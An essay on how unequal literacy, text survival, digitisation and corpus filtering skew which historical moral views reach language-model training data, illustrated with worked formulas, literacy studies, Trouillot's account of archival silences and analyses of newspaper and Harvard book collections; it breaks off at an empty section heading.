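# Whose past moral views survive in training text, and what base models inherit from them

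## Base models, training text and the path from belief to corpus

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text from a huge collection of documents. This collection, its pretraining corpus, usually includes web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Some of the documents are old sermons, pamphlets, court judgments and newspaper columns that argue about right and wrong. Only a fraction of the people who held moral views at the time wrote such documents, and their writings have survived unevenly, so the old moral views in a corpus are not a fair sample of what people believed. To find out how unfair the sample is, one has to trace a view from the people who held it, through the documents they left, to the answers a model gives.

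### How a base model learns

Software first cuts every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, uses the example of a text that opens with "The study found that". A model might give "participants" an 8% chance of coming next, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

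The training program compares this forecast with the actual next token in the document and computes a penalty called the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 2.5 if the document continues with "participants" and about 3.5 if it continues with "students". The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) so that the loss would have been a little smaller, and moves on. Nobody has to label the text, because the document already contains the correct next token.

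A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it continues a document rather than following instructions. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since one question follows another in many documents. It also has no single voice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model needs some internal picture of Barack Obama to predict one of his speeches, and that it has to imitate everyone in a forum thread to predict the thread. They liken a base model to an author with a large cast of characters, and think it safer to attribute beliefs to the characters than to the model. This matters for moral views because a corpus that contains both an abolitionist newspaper and a planter's defence of slavery trains the same model to continue both.

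Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of requests and good replies, which it learns to predict the same way it learned to predict its earlier training text. Then they collect judgments about which of several replies is best and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Often they use a reward model, a separate network that learns from those judgments how to score replies.

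Most of the computing time goes into the first stage, base training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose training data and code are public, reports that base training for the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days, on more than five trillion tokens, and post-training took about nine days. The two stages overlap in content, though, because Olmo's developers put instructions and step-by-step reasoning into a later part of base training to make post-training easier. A base model like this has therefore already been trained on some assistant-style text.

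### What it can mean to inherit a moral view

To say that a model "inherits" values from its training text can mean two things. One is its default answer, given when the prompt names no era, culture or speaker. The other is recoverability, meaning how well it can reproduce a position in its holders' own terms when the context calls for it. If someone asks whether young children should work in cotton mills and the model answers no, that is its default. If the prompt is instead the first half of a mill owner's letter from 1833, recoverability is how well the model continues it with arguments that mill owners really made, about family income and foreign competition, rather than a caricature they would have rejected.

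Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, between default behaviour and what they call in-context steerability, and note that neither implies the other. They trained copies of three existing models, each copy toward one side of a cultural disagreement such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. The copies soon defaulted to the trained side's action. They also became worse at choosing the other side's action when told to, and at recognising which action that was.

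The researchers then gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little extra practice on recognition only. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on questions held back from training, while the default mostly stayed the same. The small amount of practice needed suggests that the opposing view had become hard to reach rather than vanished, although some of the recovery may have come from similar wording in the practice and steering questions. The results also depended on the form of the test. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action from a list of two could still argue for it in their own words, at least until training went further. The dilemmas were present-day and the training was deliberately lopsided, so the numbers do not carry over to old moral views, but those views may also be recoverable even if they never appear in a model's default answers.

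The usual way to trace where a model's lean came from is to compare the base model with its post-trained version. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reasons that a pattern already present in the base model comes from pretraining, while one that appears only afterwards points to post-training. The comparison is difficult because a base model takes raw text and an assistant takes a formatted conversation. *Principled Under Pressure* therefore presents its base-model figure as a measurement in one format, not as a validated comparison.

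*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of this kind of inheritance. It compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the Gemma-based ones leaned toward words about relationships and the Llama-based ones toward words about individual achievement. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained models on which the reward models were built. Google and Meta release these models' parameters but not their training corpora, so outsiders cannot trace the split to particular documents.

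*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also points to pretraining. It examined the internal activity of 14 models, half of them base models, and found that the base models already distinguished care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in ways that matched human judgments. Post-training altered that structure selectively. Even the assistant's character seems to originate in pretraining, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces it mainly to helpful human characters that base models could already imitate. But a model can have the concept of authority without leaning toward any verdict on, say, whether wives should obey husbands. To explain a model's verdicts, one has to look at what its training text contains. The connection is plain when the corpus is narrow enough. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model trained on pre-modern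 works, warns that the model reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

### The selection chain

Between a belief and a corpus lie several steps at which text drops out or multiplies. For a view *k*, the amount of text that reaches the model is

Tₖ = Nₖ × aₖ × sₖ × dₖ × fₖ × rₖ

and the view's share of the corpus is that product divided by the sum over all views:

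Pₖ = Tₖ / Σⱼ Tⱼ

N is the number of people who hold the view, and a is the average amount of text each of them publishes about it. A share s of that text survives, a share d of the surviving text is digitised in usable form, and a share f of the digitised text passes the filters that corpus builders apply. The model trains on the remaining text an average of r times. Text can repeat because the corpus contains duplicate copies or because developers choose to repeat it. Olmo's developers removed duplicates across the whole corpus and then repeated some of the remaining text according to its quality score.

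An invented example shows how the steps combine. In a society of 100 people, 80 hold view A and 20 hold view B. The holders of A publish one book for every ten people (a = 0.1), half of their text survives, and half of that is digitized (s = 0.5, d = 0.5). The holders of B publish one book each, and libraries keep and digitize more of their text (a = 1, s = 0.8, d = 0.8). Filters keep 90% of each group's text. The model trains on A's text once and B's twice.

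| Stage | View A | View B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Published text | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Surviving text | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Digitised and usable | 2 | 12.8 | 14% |
| Past the filters | 1.8 | 11.52 | 14% |
| Counting repetitions | 1.8 | 23.04 | 7% |

View A starts with a four-to-one majority but ends with about 7% of the text, while B has the other 93%. The filter removes a tenth of the text for each view, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. The final ratio of B to A is ¼ × 10 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1 × 2 = 12.8. Publishing has the largest effect, but survival and digitisation together multiply the ratio by more than two and a half, even though neither would look alarming alone.

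If a view's holders could not write or had no access to a press, then a is zero, the product is zero, and no amount of scanning or repetition can bring their text back. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that nobody can "de-bias" the silences in archives or model them away. It advises AI researchers to document whose perspectives a dataset contains instead of trying to make it representative. Someone who finds that 7% of a corpus supports A also can't infer how many people held A without knowing the other factors.

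The factors are also not independent. Multiplying them is exact only if each share is measured on the text that got through the previous step, but real estimates tend to come from separate sources, such as a library survey and a scanning project. For example, view A's published text might be half in books and half in pamphlets. Suppose 90% of the books survive and libraries digitise 90% of the survivors, while for pamphlets both figures are 10%. The average survival rate and the plain average of the two digitisation rates are both 0.5, as in the table. But almost all the surviving text is in books, so the true digitisation rate among survivors is 0.82, and A makes up about 11% of the corpus instead of 7%. Hardly any of that text comes from A's pamphleteers.

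Similar links occur throughout the chain. A poor scan makes text harder to use and more likely to fail a filter. When developers use the same quality score to admit documents and to decide how often to repeat them, f and r rise together. Even N and a can be linked, because people seldom write pamphlets defending something that nobody around them disputes.

The formula's other limit is that it counts only text by a view's holders. Much of what a modern corpus contains about an old view was written by other people, such as historians, opponents, novelists and encyclopedia writers. None of that text belongs in A's 7%, but the model still learns from it. The model may learn to state view A competently from writers who thought A monstrous, and learn their verdict too. That could raise A's recoverability while pushing the default answer away from A.

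### Skewed compared with what

The corpus in the example can be called skewed only relative to a baseline, which could be either past population opinion or past written opinion. Holders of A were 80% of the population, but they wrote 29% of the published text and account for 7% of the corpus. Their loss is large against either baseline, but much larger against population opinion. The drop from 80% to 29% happened while these people were alive, because some wrote and others did not. Archives, scanning projects and corpus builders caused the drop from 29% to 7%, and in principle some of it could be repaired. A corpus that reproduced everything ever printed, in perfect proportion, would have no skew against written opinion, but A's share would still be only 29%.

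The word "culture" can mean a group of people or the works they leave behind, and a corpus contains only the works. Klein and colleagues ask AI researchers to be careful about which meaning they intend.

A model's answers are a third level, separate from what people believed and what the text contains. A 7% share of the text does not mean that 7% of answers will favour A, because answers also depend on the prompt, the surrounding documents and any post-training. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) dealt with all three levels in *Time Machine Experiments*. They had talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930, complete sentences adapted from old survey questions on subjects such as married women's paid work and capital punishment. They describe such a model as "a generative extension of what was written and preserved", and reject reading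 its output as what people in 1930 believed.

Eight of their twelve sentences came from old Gallup polls, which allowed a rough check. The model's usual verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight, while guessing would match about four. There are several possible explanations for the three misses. The press before 1930 may have differed from the public, the surviving press may not represent everything that was printed, or the model may have learned its text badly. Opinion may also have changed before anyone took a poll, since the oldest available poll on abortion dates from 1962, more than thirty years after the model's last document.

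## Who could write, and which writings survived

In the invented example above, view A lost most of its majority at the publishing step. Access to writing was similarly unequal in real societies. For most of recorded history, most adults could not have written a page of argument, and those who could were richer and more often male than everyone else. Only part of what they wrote survived, because copyists and libraries did not keep everything, censors suppressed some texts, and others were lost by accident.

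### What signatures reveal about literacy

Historians usually estimate past literacy by counting signatures on documents such as witness statements and marriage registers. People who could not write their names made a mark instead, often a cross, and historians count them as illiterate. The English evidence is best from 1754 onward, when a new law required couples marrying in church to sign or mark a register. For earlier centuries, historians have only petitions, wills and court papers, which cover some social groups much better than others.

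David Cressy made the first full-scale study of literacy in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England based on signatures. *Counting signatures*, Christopher Hill's review of Cressy's book, reports his estimate that about two in three men and nine in ten women were illiterate. Class differences were just as large. *'The Rabble that Cannot Read'?* (Hailwood, 2014) reports that in the seventeenth century nearly all gentlemen counted as literate, but only about 60% of tradesmen and wealthier farmers, and 15–20% of poorer farmers and labourers. Literacy also varied by place. By the end of the century about half of London's women could sign their names. In the small Scottish town of Kinghorn in 1581, 84% of the 379 men who subscribed a confession of faith could not write their names, and neither could any of the 414 women.

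Long-run charts combine such samples. Our World in Data's *Historical literacy in England, by sex* uses church-court declarations from the Norwich diocese, witness statements from northern England and nineteenth-century marriage registers, and notes that the figures are not nationally representative. A rise in the charted literacy rate may therefore partly reflect a change in which people the records covered.

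A signature is also a poor test of whether someone could read. Schools generally taught reading first, so a child who left early might read print but still sign with a cross. In *Reading, Writing, and Initialing*, Hubbard (2015) examined how London women marked their court statements and argued that those who wrote their initials had begun to learn to read. By that measure, reading had spread much further down the social scale than writing. Swedish and Finnish clergy left more direct evidence, because after 1620 they tested their parishioners' reading and recorded the results.

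Hailwood is less sure that initials imply reading. In *The Rabble that Can Write* (2023) he ranks the marks on rural English documents by the pen skill they required, from full signatures through initials and drawings of tools to circles and crosses. Only 2% were indistinct scrawls, so most people had held a pen before. But Frances Coward, a Somerset widow who had signed a will with a neat "F C", told a court in 1680 that she could neither read nor write. Hailwood calls this skill with single letters "letteracy".

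The dispute about reading matters less for a training corpus than for social history, because people who read but did not write left no text. Signature counts probably overstate how many people wrote, since many who could sign a register would never have written a letter to a newspaper or a treatise on usury.

### From writing to publishing

Published authors were a much smaller group. The economist Joel Waldfogel used authors' first names to measure women's share of them. *The Growth of Female Authorship in the US Book Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of his results, reports that women wrote 10% of the nineteenth-century books in the Library of Congress. Their share of new books was 18% in 1960 and about 25% in 1970, and they wrote the majority by 2020. The US Copyright Office counted registered works of all kinds and found that women were 27.9% of the authors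 in 1978, rising to 38.5% over the next four decades (Price 2022, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases New Report and Dataset*).

If men and women were equally numerous, a 10% share for women means that men left nine times as many library books per person. This ratio depends both on what women published and on what the library acquired. The count also misclassifies George Eliot as a man. Women writers disagreed with one another on most moral questions, including whether women should vote, so none of these figures measures how common a view was. They do show that men wrote the overwhelming majority of nineteenth-century books about a wife's duties.

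Some people could not write because the law prohibited teaching them. In 1740, South Carolina prohibited teaching enslaved people to write, and in 1830, North Carolina prohibited teaching them to read or write. In *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, Lauren Klein attributes the scarcity of first-hand accounts by enslaved people to power over both who could write and what entered the archive.

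Other communities had no script and no need for one. They taught right and wrong through proverbs, songs, stories and recited law. Such teaching enters a corpus only if someone writes it down. For many peoples, that person was a missionary, a colonial official or an anthropologist, who chose the speaker, the questions and the language of the translation. Literate societies had oral cultures too. Hubbard cites the historian Adam Fox's judgment that the rhymes, charms and tales of ordinary Englishwomen "remained relatively untouched by the influence of the written word". The authorship factor in the selection chain is close to zero for people in these oral cultures, even where nobody was trying to silence them.

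### Trouillot's four moments

The best-known account of how gaps like these arise is Michel-Rolph Trouillot's *Silencing the Past* (1995; new edition 2015). Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist and historian, distinguished two senses of "history", which Age of Revolutions (2022) glosses as what happened and what we say about what happened. He argued that silences enter at four moments:

- **the making of sources**, when people record some events and not others
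- **the making of archives**, when they collect and keep some of those records
- **the making of narratives**, when a writer retrieves some of the collected facts and leaves the rest
- **the making of history "in the final instance"**, when people decide in retrospect what was significant.

The making of sources corresponds to the authorship factor in the selection chain, and the making of archives corresponds to the survival factor. The chain has no factor for narratives or retrospective significance. Both shape second-hand accounts, which the chain does not count.

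Trouillot warned that the moments overlap in practice, and that silences with different origins need different remedies. In the case of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, Trouillot only had to rearrange evidence that was already available. He had no new facts to add about the revolution as a whole, so he compared the assumptions of the time with what later historians wrote.

That revolution began in August 1791, when enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and ended with Haiti's independence in 1804. Trouillot calls it "unthinkable even as it happened" in the chapter *An Unthinkable History*. A colonist wrote home in 1790 that a revolt was impossible and that he slept with his doors and windows open. When news of the rising reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the antislavery Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the assembly that the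 report had to be false because slaves could not conceive of rebellion on their own. Once the facts were undeniable, writers said that royalists, the British, republicans or free people of mixed race had organised it.

Saint-Domingue had about half a million slaves, and their uprising suggests that a great many of them believed enslaved people had a right to free themselves by force and govern themselves. Yet Trouillot finds no public debate on that right in France, England or the United States in 1791. Most slaves could not read, and print was no use for organising a revolt on plantations. The revolution produced texts, including Toussaint Louverture's proclamation of 1793 and the constitution of 1805, but Trouillot thinks the revolutionaries expressed their ideas mainly through their actions.

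Later historians had no such excuse, because French officials had left plenty of records. Trouillot describes two ways of playing down the Haitian Revolution. "Formulas of erasure", common in general works, leave it out. For example, a popular Penguin dictionary of modern history had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, although France lost more men there than at Waterloo. "Formulas of banalization", common among specialists, treat each escape or riot as a separate incident caused by something like hunger or a cruel master, so that the events no longer appear to form a revolution.

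"Unthinkable" may be too strong a word. Planters passed laws against the resistance they denied, and a famous Enlightenment history of the colonies included a passage about an imagined black Spartacus. Trouillot answers that the passage warned Europeans to reform and did not defend a slave's right to revolt. *Beyond Trouillot* also points to nineteenth-century Haitian historians such as Baron de Vastey and Thomas Madiou, whose ideas influenced later scholarship even though most Western historians have never heard of them. The silence around their books arose from what people elsewhere chose to read and cite.

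Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, applies this thinking to AI and calls training data an archive. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain good forest management. All four omitted Indigenous practices, although mainstream environmental research documents them at length, and all four described them when she asked. Neither authorship nor survival explains the omission, since the writing existed and the models had learned from it.

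### How texts last, and how people destroy them

Before print, a text lasted only as long as people kept and copied it. Fire, damp and insects destroyed some manuscripts, and owners destroyed many more because the parchment was worth more to them than the words. Bookbinders strengthened spines with strips of old books, tailors cut pages into measuring strips, and someone stiffened a bishop's mitre with a leaf of Old Norse tales. Print multiplied the copies, but publishers reprinted only what they expected to sell, so unfashionable views could go out of circulation without being censored.

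Libraries also chose which writings to buy and keep. Klein notes that HathiTrust, a digital library built from the scanned collections of research libraries, reflects what those libraries chose to collect rather than everything published. Their choices affect research that uses HathiTrust. The sample of 100,000 novels that Evans (2024) discusses in *What can we learn from 100,000 novels, over 300 years?* comes largely from the same collections.

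Censorship stops some people from writing, through fear of punishment, and removes what others have written, through bans and burnings. In the fourth century the emperor Constantine ordered the burning of the works of Arius, a priest who taught that Christ was a created being. Most of what remains of Arius's verse treatise, the *Thalia*, comes from quotations by his opponent Athanasius. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books in Yucatán, and scholars now know of only four surviving Maya books. Readers can still reconstruct much of Arius's position, though mainly from lines that an enemy selected, whereas four books cannot give a comparable picture of Maya moral thought.

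### Estimating how many works vanished

In *Forgotten Books* (2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues used a method from ecology to estimate how much medieval storytelling has vanished. Ecologists never see every species in a forest, so they estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. Kestemont and colleagues treated each heroic or chivalric tale as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. They counted tales in six languages and excluded oral circulation.

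| Language | Known works | In one copy | In two copies | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

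In total, 799 of an estimated 1,170 works are known, and 3,648 of roughly 40,600 manuscripts. Works survive much better than manuscripts because a single copy is enough to save a work.

The estimate of lost works comes from a formula called Chao1:

lost works ≈ f₁² / (2 f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of works that survive in exactly one copy and f₂ is the number that survive in exactly two. (The full formula also multiplies by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of manuscripts, but this hardly changes the result when n is large.) Suppose scholars know 100 works, of which 40 survive in one copy, 20 in two and 40 in three or more. The formula gives 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 lost works, so there were originally about 140 works, of which 71% survive.

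The formula assumes that each of *W* works had the same expected number of surviving copies, *m*, and that the actual number varied only by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such random counts, the expected number of works is We⁻ᵐ with no surviving copies, mWe⁻ᵐ with one and m²We⁻ᵐ/2 with two. Squaring the second quantity and dividing by twice the third gives We⁻ᵐ, the expected number of lost works. In the example, 40 works survive in one copy and 20 in two, so *m* is 1 and a work is as likely to leave no copy as to leave one.

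When *m* varies, as it does among real works, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that f₁² is at most 2f₂ times the number of lost works, apart from sampling noise. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the loss, and the survival rates in the table are maximums. Pooling languages with different survival rates lowers the estimate. Applying the formula to each language in the table separately and adding the results gives about 490 lost works, while applying it to the pooled counts gives about 370.

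Suppose censors also burned every copy of 100 other pamphlets. These add nothing to f₁ or f₂, so the estimate stays at 40 when the true loss is 140. A work unseen today may also be sitting uncatalogued in a library. This possibility matters in *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which uses the same family of methods to judge how much Gregorian chant scholars have yet to record.

The formula also doesn't use any information about what the works said. It would give the same result whether the 40 lost works all defended serfdom or all attacked it. Sorting the survivors by opinion could tell us a little more. Suppose 40 of the 100 known works support view A, with 30 surviving in one copy and 5 in two, and 60 support view B, with 10 in one copy and 15 in two. The formula then gives 90 lost works for A and about 3 for B, so A's share would be 40% of the known works but about 67% of the originals. The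 estimate for A is sensitive to small changes because only five of its works survive in two copies. If six did, the estimate would fall from 90 to 75. A view with no surviving works would not appear at all. Kestemont and colleagues sorted their tales by language, not by opinion.

### Is loss random with respect to opinion?

If survival were random, the surviving text would be smaller than the original but roughly representative of it. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) tested how far chance alone can explain survival, but they did not look at opinion. They simulated thousands of works whose manuscripts each had a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being lost in every three-month step. Copying stopped after 250 simulated years, and losses continued for another 250.

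In the version of Camps and colleagues' simulation that best matched French chivalric tales, scribes copied each manuscript about twice in its lifetime. This version implied that 40–50% of works and about 1% of manuscripts survive, somewhat fewer than Kestemont and colleagues estimated. When Camps and colleagues applied the Chao1 estimator to their simulated survivors, it overstated survival by a factor of two, because many simulated works had almost no chance of leaving a copy. The error may be smaller for real tales, because copies are spread differently across them.

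Chance explained a good deal, including most of an old puzzle about why manuscript family trees usually split into exactly two branches at the root. But it did not explain why a few works have so many copies, or why the dates of surviving manuscripts rise and fall with plague, war and literary fashion. Camps and colleagues conclude that selection or outside events probably also played a part, but their findings are not yet evidence that opinion decided what survived.

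Even when every manuscript is equally likely to be lost, unpopular views tend to lose a larger share of their works, because those works have fewer copies. If each manuscript independently has a 9% chance of surviving, a work with one copy disappears 91% of the time, one with ten copies 39% of the time and one with fifty copies less than 1% of the time. A minority view still keeps its share of the surviving pages on average, but whole arguments can disappear with the lost works.

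Manuscripts did not all have the same chance of surviving. Kestemont and colleagues cite estimates for the Holy Roman Empire of about 7% survival for ordinary manuscripts and about 20% for expensive ones, although these come from the catalogues of well-protected libraries. The owners of expensive books presumably had different views from their tenants on tithes, rents or usury. Constantine and Landa, among others, had books burned for the beliefs they contained. Survival was therefore not always random, but randomness may still be a fair approximation where two sides wrote in the same formats, sold to similar buyers and faced no censor, as rival pamphleteers in a free press sometimes did. Nobody has a survival rate for moral views in general, and the figures for Arthurian romance cannot be used as one.

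### Speech that someone else wrote down

People who could not write appear in the record because courts, tax collectors and employers wrote about them. Hailwood's best example is David Webber, a Somerset thatcher whose hay kept disappearing in the winter of 1688–89. Webber wrote his initials on twelve scraps of paper, and his wife mixed them into the stack. After the next theft, he found three of the scraps on the ground where a neighbour's horses were eating. His account survives because he gave it to a court and a clerk wrote it down.

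Such records can preserve the views of people who published nothing, including what they thought a neighbour owed them. But the clerk rewrote their speech in the third person and in legal phrases. Frances Coward, for example, probably did not call herself "this deponent". The court chose the questions, and witnesses had reasons to say what would help them. Court records also overrepresent quarrels. A wife's statement in a suit over cruelty may explain in detail where she thought a husband's authority ended, but thousands of other wives, who may have disagreed with her, never came before a judge.

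Petitions come closer to advocacy because they argue for something. A literate neighbour or lawyer usually drafted them in the respectful formulas that officials expected, so the signers' marks show what people were willing to support, not how they would have put it. Ledgers record what people did but rarely why. An account book may show that labourers stayed away from work on a saint's day after the authorities abolished the holiday, which suggests that they still valued it, but the entry is in the employer's words and usually concerns the employer's money.

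Testimony recorded by clerks is good evidence that a view existed, and it sometimes preserves the reasons behind it, but it is poor evidence of how many people held that view. A base model trained on this testimony also learns the clerk's prose, so it may reproduce a deposition convincingly but do poorly at reproducing how the witness talked at home.

In an early negotiation with French representatives, the leaders of the Haitian rebels asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and for an end to whipping. Trouillot reads these demands as expressing a peasant's idea of freedom, not one borrowed from Paris. He adds that most historians of the revolution knew of the demands but ignored them.

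## Which dates and languages dominate digital text

A letter in an archive can influence a language model only after someone has photographed it and software has converted the image to text. Libraries have digitized only part of their holdings, depending on who paid for the scanning, what copyright law allowed and how well the print aged. Digitized text is therefore a selection from writing that had already survived fire, damp and copyists' decisions about what to copy.

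### From page to file

When a book is digitized, a camera captures each page and optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the image into text. Newspapers are harder because each page packs many unrelated items into narrow columns. The Library of Congress's Chronicling America collection contains nearly 20 million scans of old American newspapers, but its own text files often scramble articles, headlines and advertisements together. *American Stories* (Dell, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the text in four steps. One program drew boxes around the headlines, articles, advertisements and pictures. A second picked out boxes too damaged to read, a third transcribed the remaining articles and headlines, and a set of rules matched each headline to its article. On ten pages that students had typed out by hand, the output had about five errors per hundred characters. The finished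 dataset has 65.6 billion tokens, most of them from the early twentieth century.

Some text is lost during digitization. The second program classed 26 million of 438 million article boxes as illegible, and the rate varied by place and period. Dell and colleagues left 221 million advertisements untranscribed because of their unusual fonts and complicated layouts. In a Southern paper of the 1840s, the advertisements would include slave auctions and rewards for runaways. The researchers also skipped foreign-language newspapers, which the software read badly, so they left out the arguments that German-speaking immigrants had among themselves. These choices affect whose words reach a model, even though none of them was based on the content of the texts.

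The software can also fail completely on old print. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals, and corrected a sample by hand. Where the text was legible, the software got only 0.68% of characters wrong, but 45% of the sampled passages could not be corrected.

### Which newspapers were scanned first

To find out whether scanning has favoured one side of an argument, researchers need a list of what was originally published. For Victorian newspapers, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Whose news?*, used *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers that recorded each paper's price, place of publication and declared politics. They matched editions of the directory from 1846 to 1920 to the British Newspaper Archive as it stood in 2021, with about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words. They call this method an "environmental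 scan" because it compares a digital collection with everything published at the time.

About 20% of British newspaper titles had been digitised. The proportion fell almost continuously from around 1860, because the press grew faster than the scanned sample. For nearly the whole period, Liberal papers' share of the archive was about ten percentage points above their share of the directories. Conservative papers were also over-represented, but by less. Neutral and Independent papers were generally under-represented by around five points, even though together they made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest group by the 1890s.

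The imbalance affects moral vocabulary because the papers wrote about different things. The words that most distinguished Liberal papers included "temperance", "liquor", "evils", "chapel" and "people", while those for Conservative papers included "diocese", "gentry" and "society". Neutral papers stood out for their sports coverage. A model trained on the archive therefore gets proportionally more of the quarrel between church and chapel than a reader of the full range of Victorian newspapers would have.

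Beelen and colleagues measured the overall mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here p lists the share of each political label in the archive, and q lists the shares a representative archive would have. The result is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no label in common. An archive that was 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative would score about 0.15 against an even split.

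The score depends on the choice of q, so the researchers tried three. The first copied the proportions in the directories, and the second gave every label an equal share. The third was a compromise that gave a label with c titles out of N a weight of c / (N + cp), where p is now a single number the researcher sets. If 400 of 1,000 titles were Liberal and 10 were Radical, a p of 10 would shrink the Liberal lead from 40 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Radical papers, which included Chartist, labour and socialist titles, are fairly represented under the first choice because there were so few of them. Under the other two they are underrepresented, increasingly so after the 1870s. Beelen and colleagues take this seriously because these papers claimed to speak for the working-class majority.

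The order of scanning explains much of the political skew. The first projects, from 2004 to 2009, served academic users, and curators chose long-running, "serious" papers from different regions. Such papers tended to be partisan. The early batches favoured first Conservative and then Liberal titles. About a third of the way through the scanning, the share of Neutral papers rose steeply as the audience shifted to people researching local and family history. The archive became more representative as it grew, but the early batches still circulate as separate datasets, so two developers who both train on "British newspapers" may be using collections with different political leanings.

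OCR errors add another skew. Misreadings made up 42.5% of the words most typical of Liberal papers, compared with 1.5% for Conservative papers. The figure was 38% for papers costing a penny or less and under 1% for more expensive ones. These percentages cover only the most distinctive words, not the whole text, but they suggest that errors are more common in cheap papers, possibly because of poor paper and ink. OCR errors therefore put Liberal papers at a disadvantage, although libraries had favoured them when choosing titles.

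The directory is an imperfect baseline. It counts titles, so a small weekly gets the same weight as a large daily. It also left out several suffragette publications that the archive now includes as newspapers.

### A million volumes from one library

Harvard's library has supplied many of the old books now used to train language models. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's release of 983,004 public-domain volumes, containing 242 billion tokens, from a scanning partnership with Google that began in 2006. The catalogue gave a usable date for 729,604 of the 1,075,899 volumes in the wider collection.

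| Published | Dated volumes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 14,116 | 1.9% |
| 1800–1819 | 17,564 | 2.4% |
| 1820–1879 | 257,101 | 35.2% |
| 1880–1919 | 393,878 | 54.0% |
| 1920–1929 | 22,601 | 3.1% |
| 1930 and later | 24,344 | 3.3% |

Nearly nine in ten of the dated volumes come from the century after 1820, and more than half from its last forty years. 131,338 volumes date from the 1900s, but only 4,960 from the 1930s. Copyright is one likely reason for the decline, because American books published from 1923 onward could still be protected when the scanning began. It is probably not the only reason, since the count had already halved in the 1910s. The dates are those of editions, so an 1890 printing of Aristotle counts as a book from 1890.

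Law accounts for 13% of the volumes, and philosophy, psychology and religion together for 12%, so the collection contains plenty of moral argument. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that it was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic. Extracting part of it can add further skew. *Institutional Books* (2026), a later paper on 22.6 million pictures from the same volumes, reports that the pictures are more weighted toward recent and English-language books than the text is. It suggests that Harvard's collecting practices and the extraction software may both have contributed.

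Harvard's choices carry over into other corpora. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 to train a model only on text from that period. The Harvard release supplied 97.7% of the tokens, and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supplied 0.07%. A separate pamphlet collection added about 80,000 tokens, roughly a third the length of an average Harvard volume. Some pamphlets may also be bound into the Harvard books, but the writing of campaigners who argued in cheap print clearly makes up little of such a corpus.

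The Harvard scans come from Google Books, which critics have long considered a poor sample of culture. In 2011, Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues published word counts from about five million of Google's scanned books and used them to chart cultural change. Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds objected in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015) that the collection resembles a library, with about one copy of each book. A novel that a million people read counts no more than one that few people read, and a single prolific author can noticeably shift the figures. They also found that scientific writing makes up a growing share of the collection through the twentieth century. The frequency of a word like "duty" might therefore fall only because the sample contains more scientific writing.

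Other open corpora draw on more libraries and include newspapers. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens of openly licensed or public-domain text, including 886 billion from historical books and periodicals. American newspapers supply 199 billion tokens and French ones 111 billion. Newspapers are closer to what ordinary people read than a university library is, but they have the selection and OCR problems that Beelen and colleagues found.

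### The copyright gap

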